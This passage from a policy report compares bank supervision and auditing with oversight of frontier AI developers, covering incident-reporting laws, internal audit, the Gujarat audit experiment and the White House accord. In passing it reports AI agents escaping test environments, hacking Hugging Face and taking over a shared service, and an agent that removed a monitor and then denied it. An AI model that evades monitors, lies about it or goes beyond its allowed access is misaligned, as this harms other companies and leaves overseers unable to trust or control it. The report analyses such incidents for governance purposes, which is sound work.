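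Workplace injuries resemble the operational incidents in this report much more than bad loans do, because injuries and incidents both usually happen when people don't follow a process or nobody has fixed a hazard. However, the California inspectors mostly enforced fixed safety rules, so the study shows that inspections help but provides little evidence on whether inspectors should have wide discretion. It also concerns familiar hazards that many workplaces share, whereas an AI examiner would often have to recognize new ones.

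| Study | What differed between the firms | What it measured | Operational failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandrac and Schlusche | Sudden loss of supervisors | Risky investments, growth, failure | No |
| Hirtle and colleagues | Hours of supervision | Bad loans, volatility of earnings | No, except as part of earnings |
| Correia and colleagues | Strictness of the supervisor | Recognized losses, closures, lending | No |
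| Aldasoro and colleagues | Regional quality of supervision | Operational and cyber losses | Yes |
| Levine and colleagues | Random inspection | Workplace injuries and their cost | Yes, but not in finance |

The best-designed studies either measure something other than operational losses or cover a different industry, and the one study of operational losses at banks has a weak design. But all of them suggest that oversight helps, even though they cover very different kinds of oversight. Supervision would probably reduce some operational incidents at AI developers, provided the supervisors had access and knew what to look for.

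### What authorities can do to a frontier developer now

No authority has the combination of access, private findings and gradual escalation that bank supervisors use. The European Commission comes closest.

| Authority | Deadline for reporting incidents | Access to the developer | Main sanctions | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | Can demand documents and evaluate a model, including its source code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; can restrict or recall a model | Enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
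| California, under SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Receives published frameworks and confidential risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Receives published frameworks and confidential risk summaries | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | January 1, 2027 |
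| US federal bodies | No general duty specific to frontier developers | Voluntary tests; documents demanded in investigations | Depend on the law broken | No dedicated statute |

The Commission's powers cover the makers of general-purpose models, and the law sets extra duties for the most capable ones. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. For a developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The law provides for requests and evaluations but doesn't place examiners inside the company. By the end of November 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is little time for an investigation to end in a fine.

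California's law has been in force longest. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents to the state's emergency services office, and it protects whistleblowers. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November shows that a state can also respond forcefully to incidents in court. A lawsuit can win damages and bring out evidence, but it starts after the harm and makes both sides careful about what they admit. Ideally, supervisors would have dealt with the shared service in June.

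New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office within the state's financial regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will administer the act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the office has opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, 2027. It is too early to report how the office uses its powers.

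Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. New York's shorter deadline has attracted more attention, but the definition of an incident matters more. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report four kinds of event:

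- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

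A thief could copy a frontier model's weights without triggering the first of these if nobody got hurt. The Hugging Face breach injured no one and, as far as anyone knows, cost far less than $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behavior met the test for deception. The same condition applies to the agent that removed a monitor in October and then denied it. The European code of practice is broader here because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, including theft of weights.

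The deadline also starts only when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a 72-hour rule would not have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach. A reporting duty can even discourage a company from looking for incidents. An examiner with access to the records can look for them without waiting for the company to notice.

New York's law has some features of supervision. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the office a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A developer also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published framework, although it writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes a reason within 30 days. The office can adopt regulations and charge developers for its running costs. But the Act's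 sections on transparency, reporting and penalties don't let the office send examiners into a company, and the penalties are small. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a first fine of $1 million is 0.005 percent of that revenue.

In New York, DIGIT receives the reports and the attorney general brings cases. A new research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, and has encouraged employees of AI companies to submit complaints, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Dividing responsibility this way brings in more expertise than a small office could have alone. However, the savings and loan system also separated the people who gathered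 facts from those who acted on them, and the two groups reportedly communicated poorly.

The office can share incident reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing so through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would let several small offices see the same incidents. The public will see much less, because the incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law and the annual report New York will publish from 2028 will give anonymized totals.

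Federal bodies have narrower powers over developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models that companies agree to submit, but it isn't a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, such as false safety claims, and can demand documents in those investigations. Crowell & Moring noted in late November that the new majorities in Congress had promised to legislate. It also noted that the laws of New York, California and Illinois had become a national standard in practice. Illinois also requires outside audits. New York's law already lets the office accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

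### Regulating the company and not the model

Bank supervisors oversee a bank as a whole rather than each of its loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI law should likewise cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. They would apply it to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development or on computing power.

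Under most existing laws, whether a developer is covered depends on its models. New York's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations. Models also perform better when they have more time to work on a question, and the computation they use then doesn't count as training.

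Counting the calculations is also difficult. A regulator must decide whether to count failed training runs, the computing power used to generate training data, and a model's continued learning after release. If one AI model helps design a successor that needs less computing power to train, the successor may fall below the threshold even though it is more capable. New York counts later training as well as the original run, which settles some of these questions. But companies can design around each such rule, and regulators with few experts would have to spend their time checking the counts.

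The best argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that operational failures usually aren't specific to one model. The problems at OpenAI included a shared internal service, an alert that staff dismissed and leaders who didn't know what colleagues had seen in May. A supervisor who examined each new model before release would have had little reason to look at any of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan give similar examples, such as protecting secret training methods and watching for sabotage by insiders. They also think an important task of regulation at this stage is to help the public and government learn what the risks are, which is easier when officials can see the whole company.

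A revenue threshold, like a capital charge based on income, would miss a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing. New York's additional duties apply only to developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A proposed successor, RAISE Act 2.0, would close this gap by covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. It would also charge fines by the day, so a repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million.

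Spending is still only a rough sign of danger. A small company might find a much cheaper way to train a capable model, and a group that stole a model's weights would have spent almost nothing on training. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses should keep some role. Criminal law can deal with the thieves, but regulators would need a second test, based on what a model can do, to cover a small company with a frontier model. A spending threshold would be simple to apply to the five to ten American companies Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, and officials could use the time saved to examine those companies' controls.

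## What do internal risk and audit teams do, and do they reduce failures?

A supervisor can't test every control at a bank, so it relies partly on the bank's own risk and audit teams. According to the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), supervisors should assess a bank's internal auditors and then decide how far to use their work. No authority regularly does this for frontier developers, so a developer's board has to judge the quality of the company's teams by itself.

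### A risk function that can object

The risk function is the second line in the three lines model. It doesn't build or sell anything, so it has less reason than a product team to play down danger. Before a hacking test, for example, the research team might rate the chance of escape as low because its sandbox has held so far. The risk function could ask when anyone last tried to break out of it, and which other systems the sandbox can reach. If the answers were poor, it could delay the test or take the disagreement to a senior executive.

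An independent risk officer might also have let OpenAI's hacking test continue after the June 27 alert, but would have had no stake in finishing it.

A company can easily give its risk function this power on paper only. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, raise the possibility that some banks appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors, while traders and executives keep the real power. Pay is one clue to who holds that power. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research on American mortgage lenders which found that borrowers defaulted less often where the risk manager was paid more relative to the other top executives.

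AI companies can also use the three lines model to find risks that nobody is managing, which is one reason *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* gives for adopting it. A test environment that a contractor configures is a likely source of such risks.

### What internal auditors do differently

The risk function takes part in decisions as they happen, while internal auditors usually test afterwards whether the process worked. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Most directors work part-time and get their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so they need a second source.

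To keep internal audit independent, the Basel Committee doesn't want internal auditors to design, choose or run the controls they will later test. Auditors who transfer from another department should wait before they audit it. The bank should set auditors' pay independently of the business lines they examine, and give them unconditional access to its records, including the minutes of its decision-making bodies. If managers and the risk function disagree sharply about a risk and nobody has told the board, the head of internal audit should.

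People in AI often use "internal audit" more loosely, for any check that a company's own staff carry out. A safety team that tests its company's model by attacking it counts as internal audit in the stricter sense only if it is independent of management, reports to the board and examines how the company manages risk.

### One audit, from plan to closed finding

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stages of an audit and illustrates them with AI risks. The example below follows its method for a developer that wants to know how well it protects its model weights. The developer and its figures are invented, except where noted.

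The auditors start with a scored list of the company's risks. In Gomez and colleagues' illustrative list, theft of weights by a state scores 15, the joint highest, while internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. The head of audit then traces the ways weights could leave the company, such as through a hacked administrator account, a dishonest engineer or a compromised supplier, and identifies the controls that should stop each one. Protection against several of these routes depends on the same two controls: a rule that two people must approve every export of weights, and a log of where each exported copy goes. The head of audit includes an audit of both in the yearly plan, and the board approves the plan and a budget of 80 working days for that audit. Gomez and colleagues allow the same time for an audit of incident response.

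The auditors first examine the design of the approval rule, asking whether it would work if everybody followed it. It would, because the policy requires two employees and allows no exceptions. They then test how the rule operates in practice. The company exported weights 400 times in the past six months, and the auditors use a short program to check every export instead of a sample. Two employees approved 378 of the exports. For the other 22, the second approval came from an AI agent. In interviews, engineers explain that they gave the agent approval rights so that overnight jobs wouldn't have to wait for a colleague, but the people who wrote the policy didn't know about this.

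Next, the auditors try to trace those 22 copies. Five went to approved servers. Nobody can tell where the other 17 went, because those exports are more than 30 days old and the company deletes its detailed transfer records after 30 days. The auditors report the following:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Problem | An agent gave the second approval for 22 of 400 exports, and the company has no transfer records for 17 of them |
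| Possible consequence | One dishonest employee could export a model alone, and investigators might be unable to trace the copy |
| Recommendation | Remove agents' approval rights and keep transfer records for a year |
| Management's response | Agrees; will remove the rights within a week and change the record-keeping by the end of March |
| Person responsible | Head of security |

Managers then have to make the changes, and the auditors need evidence that the changes work before they close the finding. In April the auditors ask an agent to approve a dummy export, and the system blocks the approval. They also check the 190 exports since the change and find that agents approved none of them. At the old rate, agents would have approved about ten. But the change to keep records for longer is late because the company's lawyers are worried about storing data on employees. That part of the finding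 stays open, and the head of audit reports the delay to the board. The company starts keeping records for longer in May. In July the auditors confirm that records from early May still exist, and they close the finding.

The audit found a serious weakness that no incident had revealed. But the audit was slow, and a thief could have used the weakness while the auditors were still planning. It also leaves some doubt about the 378 exports that looked fine, because the log records that a second person clicked "approve" but not whether that person read the request.

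### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argues that developers' risk management methods are so new that some are bound to be flawed, and that many flaws will stay hidden unless someone has the job of looking for them. Model evaluations are the main example. A developer may not test for a certain ability, or its laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who interpret a worrying result may also want to release the model. Internal auditors could review how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and check how informative the tests are by using early results to predict later ones.

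Schuett would also have internal auditors check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Staff have a strong incentive to judge safeguards adequate when the alternative is an expensive pause. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, but auditors there could still check the goals in its safety roadmap, for example by rerunning the company's comparison with its bug bounty participants.

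Internal auditors could also keep the board better informed. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, and then most of them lost their seats. Schuett doesn't claim that internal auditors would have prevented this, but the case shows how much can depend on what directors know. Internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers, since they are independent of management but can keep secrets inside the company. Schuett concedes that this isn't a typical role for them.

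Schuett accepts three limits of internal audit, the first being that it can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and auditors who found flaws in that work might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Schuett replies that delay can also be good for the company, noting that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a weak example, because an internal audit of risk management would probably not have caught a wrong answer in a demonstration. Managers will also be more tempted to avoid audits that take longer.

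Senior managers can also gain informal control over auditors who are formally independent. The Basel Committee's rules on pay and access reduce this risk. The Committee also suggests that bank supervisors consider meeting a departing head of audit to ask why they left, which makes it riskier for managers to force one out. Frontier developers have no supervisor who would do this, though external auditors could provide a partial check.

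The last limit is that few people know both AI and auditing, and there are no established methods for auditing a frontier developer. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI experts in auditing. But the shortage matters less for operational risk than for model evaluations. The auditors in the example above needed to understand access rights, logs and human behavior, as auditors of ordinary computer systems already do.

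Schuett adds that the first developer to set up an internal audit function would probably get most of the good publicity. That is an incentive to start one, but it could also encourage a company to create one that looks good and does little. Schuett cites Power's old concern that being seen to have an external audit can matter more to an organization's legitimacy than what the audit involves.

### Four design choices

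Gomez and colleagues examine how a developer should set up an internal audit function, a question Schuett left open. They identify four decisions, each with several options.

| Decision | Option | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model's abilities and safeguards | Most direct evidence about dangerous abilities | Expensive, soon out of date, can hold up releases |
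| | The systems around it | Tests access, logs and incident response in real use | Doesn't show how dangerous the model is |
| | Governance | Cheap, and the findings last | Good paperwork can hide failed technical controls |
| Who does it | Employees | Know the company and keep its secrets inside | Outsiders may not trust them |
| | Employees and outside specialists | More expertise and credibility | Harder to coordinate |
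| | An outside firm | Quick to set up, looks independent | Has to see the most secrets, and may also sell the company advice |
| How often | Yearly | Standard practice, bearable for staff | Findings may be out of date within months |
| | Two to four times a year | More current | Heavy burden on the teams under review |
| | After an incident | Answers an urgent question in 6 to 8 weeks | Gives only limited assurance and interrupts busy staff |
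| | Continuously, by software | Finds problems almost at once | Costly to build, and somebody must check the software |
| What to see | Policies and organization charts | Little security risk | Show only what the company intends |
| | Procedures and system descriptions | Show whether controls are well designed | Could help an attacker |
| | Interviews and incident records | Show what staff really do | Often sensitive |
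| | Logs, code, test results and weights | Direct technical evidence | Greatest security risk |

Audits of the systems around the model look the most useful for the operational incidents developers have had so far. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests and the shared service that OpenAI's agents took over were both faults in those systems. Audits of governance alone can be badly misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left a known software flaw unfixed, which attackers used to break in.

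Gomez and colleagues favor a head of audit who is an employee and can bring in outside specialists. The Basel Committee similarly recommends that large banks use their own staff for most audits and outsource only particular ones. Companies can change the mix of employees and outside auditors as they grow. The British bank Monzo started with an outside firm in 2018, then combined it with its own staff, and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

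Yearly audits fit poorly with the speed of AI development. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between one audit and the next. Faster reviews help, but they may still take too long. If OpenAI had ordered a special review of 6 to 8 weeks on May 26, 2026, around the time its staff noticed agents on the internet, it would have ended between July 7 and July 21. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Auditors don't have to wait for their final report to raise problems, since the Basel Committee expects them to tell managers about significant findings promptly. But even a good internal audit team can't replace someone with the authority to stop a test the same day.

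The hardest trade-off is how much access to give auditors, who normally expect to see everything, when anyone who can copy the weights might steal them. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the access needed for a particular job, and keeping the most sensitive material in a "clean room", an environment that records everything the auditor does and lets nothing out. As a precedent, they cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior and got limited access for a fixed period to the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models.

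Auditors can often do without the sensitive material. To check that the company deployed the same model it tested, they can compare digital fingerprints (short codes computed from the model files) without opening the files. If the company won't allow even that, the auditors should say that their conclusions are limited. METR worked under this sort of constraint when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It relied mostly on written answers, interviews and a checklist, and indicated where the evidence was strong or weak.

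### Which developers have these teams

Schuett reviewed public information and found that frontier developers did not seem to have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. It was also unclear whether anyone managed all of a company's risks together. OpenAI's Preparedness team covered only catastrophic risks from its models, and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council dealt mostly with the company's ethical principles. Schuett acknowledged that the companies might have such functions without announcing them, or under other names.

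This finding should be read more narrowly for several developers. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Google, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly have internal auditors, and Anthropic, whose shares now trade, probably does too. It is unclear whether those auditors examine test environments, release decisions and the protection of weights, or mainly the accounts. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone inside or outside the companies was checking developers' overall governance or whether they followed their safety frameworks. Most checks concerned a particular model or a security certificate.

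Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team is the closest in spirit to an internal audit team because, like auditors, it looks for faults in colleagues' work. Its job is to show how the company's alignment methods could fail, and it reviewed the same sabotage report as METR. But it mainly examines the models, so a misconfigured network or an overdue security fix would fall outside its work.

The European Union's code of practice asks companies to do some of what an internal audit function does. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code's commitment 8 requires signatories to decide and document who is responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Because the company can choose who does the assessment and how, it could give the job to a risk team that reports to the chief executive on everything else. That would satisfy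 the wording without providing much independence. A stricter version could require the assessors to be independent of the teams that run the controls.

### Evidence from banks

Banks have had risk functions and internal auditors for long enough to study, but much of the research measures something other than operational losses.

Ellul and Yerramilli scored 72 large listed American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk functions. These companies held 78 percent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. A company scored higher if, for example, it had an officer in charge of company-wide risk, that officer was important within the organization, and the board oversaw risk well. During the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, companies that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had a smaller share of bad loans, higher returns on their assets, and smaller losses in share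 price on their worst 5 percent of trading days.

A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and hire a strong risk manager, without the manager making any difference. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also compared each bank with itself over time, from 1995 to 2010. When a bank had a stronger risk function in one year, it still tended to have smaller losses on the worst days of the next. A bank that became more cautious might have strengthened its risk function and taken fewer risks at the same time, but further tests suggest that this doesn't explain the whole result.

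They also found that banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade and did not strengthen them any faster. This suggests that a frightening incident doesn't automatically lead a company to build a stronger risk function, and the same may be true of AI developers.

However, share prices and bad loans are weak evidence of operational failures. In Curti and Migueis's study, this same index predicted operational losses worse than past losses did. A risk function that restrains traders may be less effective at finding faulty software.

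Erzurumlu and Avcı (2021), in *The Impact of Bank's Internal Governance Mechanism on Operational Loss*, measured operational losses at Turkey's 19 largest deposit banks from 2006 to 2012, using the regulator's records. Banks with a larger share of employees in internal audit lost less relative to their assets, as did banks with a larger share in internal control, a separate unit that checks daily operations. More audit reports and checks also went with lower losses, though the effect was much smaller than that of staffing. Professional certificates made no clear difference.

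These results fit the common-sense view that a control team needs enough people, but the estimates are hard to believe. They imply that raising the share of staff in internal audit by 0.37 percentage points, a typical difference between banks, would reduce losses by more than five times the average loss. The same equation implies that each year's losses tend to be 2.7 times the previous year's, which would soon have bankrupted every bank in the country. A few extreme cases may have distorted the estimates, since the average loss is about 150 times the median. The paper's text also contradicts its table on whether staffing or budget matters for the risk management unit. The study is weak evidence that larger control teams reduce losses, and it can't show by how much.

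Research on internal audit outside banking often measures opinions. Schuett cites work by Carcello and colleagues, published in 2020, that links internal audits to a decline in perceived risk, but managers may feel safer after an audit simply because they have had one. Schuett also cites a finding that is more relevant to AI developers. Steinbart and colleagues found in 2012 that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security.

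Estimates of internal audit's effect also depend on whether the auditors do their job. Bank Director's *Scandals and Internal Audit* reports a 2010 survey in which heads of internal audit at financial firms rated their own departments against the profession's standards. Only 60.6 percent said they fully complied with the rule requiring them to tell the board when managers leave an excessive risk unresolved. Only 38 percent said they fully met the standard for checking the quality of their own work. The true figures may well have been lower, since these were self-assessments. The survey may also help explain why researchers struggle to find a clear effect, because many of the internal audit functions they count may do little in practice.

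### Why audit did not stop Wells Fargo's false accounts

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had a risk function and internal auditors throughout the years when its employees opened millions of accounts without customers' authorization. Managers set aggressive sales targets, and some employees met them by inventing sales. The bank fired about 5,300 people for this over roughly five years, and in September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties.

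In April 2017, the bank's independent directors published an investigation, which found that the risk managers in the retail business answered mainly to the head of that business, who was also responsible for the sales targets. These managers made up much of the second line, which was supposed to challenge the business. The investigation also found that the central risk function had too little authority over them.

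Internal audit was more independent. The auditors tested how the bank detected and investigated improper sales and generally judged those controls effective, but they didn't try to find out why so many employees were cheating. The board also had poor information. Directors said they had heard in 2015 of about 230 dismissals and learned the real number only from the settlement.

The auditors might have done better to ask why so many employees were committing the same offense. A bank that catches and fires a thousand employees a year for it may be excellent at catching them, but something is clearly pushing people to commit it. That question would soon have led the auditors to the sales targets. They would then have had to criticize a powerful executive's strategy, which is much harder than reporting a missing signature.

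AI developers could make the same mistake with their agents. Suppose that before the Hugging Face breach, auditors had tested only whether OpenAI's monitors flagged suspicious activity and whether staff reviewed the alerts. They could have found real weaknesses and still missed the hacking tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. To find those tasks, they would also have needed to ask why the agents kept trying to get out.

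## Does an outside auditor correct the weaknesses of an inside one?

An internal auditor depends on the firm for a salary and a career, so criticizing a powerful executive is more dangerous for them than for an external auditor, who has other clients. But the firm usually chooses its external auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, which gives the auditor a different reason to be lenient.

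The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomized experiment at factories in western India, where auditors became far more honest after researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. The White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI companies promised to use external auditors, includes none of those changes.

### Audits in Gujarat under the old rules

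In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The scheme had many of the safeguards that people now want for AI audits. Audit teams needed specified qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm couldn't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

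*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes unreliable third-party pollution audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings. Plants could shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors known for leniency got more work. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

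### What happened when plants couldn't choose

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
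- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules, so the auditors' reports could be compared with the actual pollution in both groups.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29 percent | About 5 percent |
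| Auditors' dust and soot readings just below the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Colleges' dust and soot readings just below the limit | 19 percent | 14 percent |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Auditors were still somewhat generous, since they recorded many more readings just below the limit than the colleges did (second and third rows).

Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Since the firms were the same in both cases, much of the dishonesty came from the rules.

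### Did pollution fall too?

The new rules' effect on pollution is less certain than their effect on reporting. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, with a wide uncertainty range of about 0.02 to 0.41. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of a few extremely high readings, which they believe were genuine.

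The reduction was mainly in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per liter. Plants that discharged water without further treatment averaged 191, against a legal limit of 30. That reduction would still leave a typical one at about five times the limit, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limits didn't clearly rise.

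Honest reports put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of punishment. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 percent of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them.

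Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes support one another. An auditor who gets higher pay but no checks can keep the money without auditing any better. If checks are the only change, plants can still reward lenient auditors with more work. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. Copying only the cheapest part of the reform would therefore be risky.

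By a tentative estimate, the package cost $1,300 per plant, including equipment to reduce pollution, and produced $7,300 in benefits.

### Would the same reform work for AI?

The Gujarat method is better suited to operational controls than to assessments of how dangerous a model is, because it depends on being able to repeat the auditor's measurement. For some controls at an AI developer, a second team could do this by searching the same log of exported model weights, or by trying again to reach the internet from a test environment that the auditor had passed. But two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Paying auditors to agree with the second team would then reward them for guessing its opinion.

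Auditors in Gujarat apparently made up readings, but bias in an AI audit is more likely to come from what the auditor agrees to examine. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for example, covered only the week that OpenAI had asked about. An auditor chosen at random could have accepted the same limits. In Gujarat, regulations fixed what an audit had to cover, so an AI version of that system would also need someone other than the developer to set the scope.

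There are also far fewer AI developers than textile plants. A new auditor would need months to understand a developer's systems, and switching every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year for complicated clients. They also note that auditors may be more honest in a market with only a few large firms, because each has a reputation to protect, although recent American experience suggests that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

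### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls should also stop models from hacking other systems.
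2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. But the internal team in the second layer will lose its independence if it starts making the repairs itself.

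The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how to test the controls or whether anyone must publish the results, according to The National Law Review. It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, Business Standard reports, so they will have a large influence on the criteria for their own audits.

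| Feature | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A common pool | The developer |
| Who repeats the auditor's tests | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | Nobody specified |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | In the second year | No |
| Required qualifications | Yes | Yes | None specified |
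| Who can act on a bad report | The regulator | The regulator | The company's board |

As written, the accord is weaker than the old rules that failed in Gujarat, but it might work better in practice because a developer has more reason than a textile plant to want an honest audit. A false pollution report hurts the plant only if someone finds out, while an overlooked security flaw can let someone steal a developer's model weights. But this incentive is much weaker for failures that mainly harm other people, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems.

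On December 3, 2026, the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by then. The list of companies at the meeting has SpaceX in place of xAI.

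The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promise. But the companies had only four weeks to hire an auditor, which favors firms they already know, and the hiring deadline falls a month before the minimum standards are due. In the December statement, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", whereas in the accord it is to assess the company's controls. The statement may just be loosely worded, but taken literally, it would make the auditor part of the monitoring system that the auditor is supposed to test.

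The accord acknowledges that its steps might later become law. A federal group called the Super Intelligence Force, announced on October 4, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around the beginning of February, just after the companies' last deadline.

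### An audit firm's case for stricter audits

Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could both keep the accord's promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent quality reviews.

The article discloses that Schellman sells the kind of accredited audit Desai recommends. Strict accreditation rules could bring Schellman customers and keep out competitors, perhaps including nonprofits such as METR. Several of the proposals are still sensible. For example, auditors shouldn't judge controls they helped design, and their reports should list what they didn't examine.

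The Gujarat evidence gives less support to proposals for auditor qualifications and certification, because qualified and certified auditors filed the false reports there. Independent quality review is closer to what worked, provided the reviewers repeat some of the tests and don't just read the auditor's file.

Desai also welcomes a new service that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent tests would help an auditor keep up with new models. But if the same auditor runs them each time, they don't show whether that auditor is honest.

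### State laws

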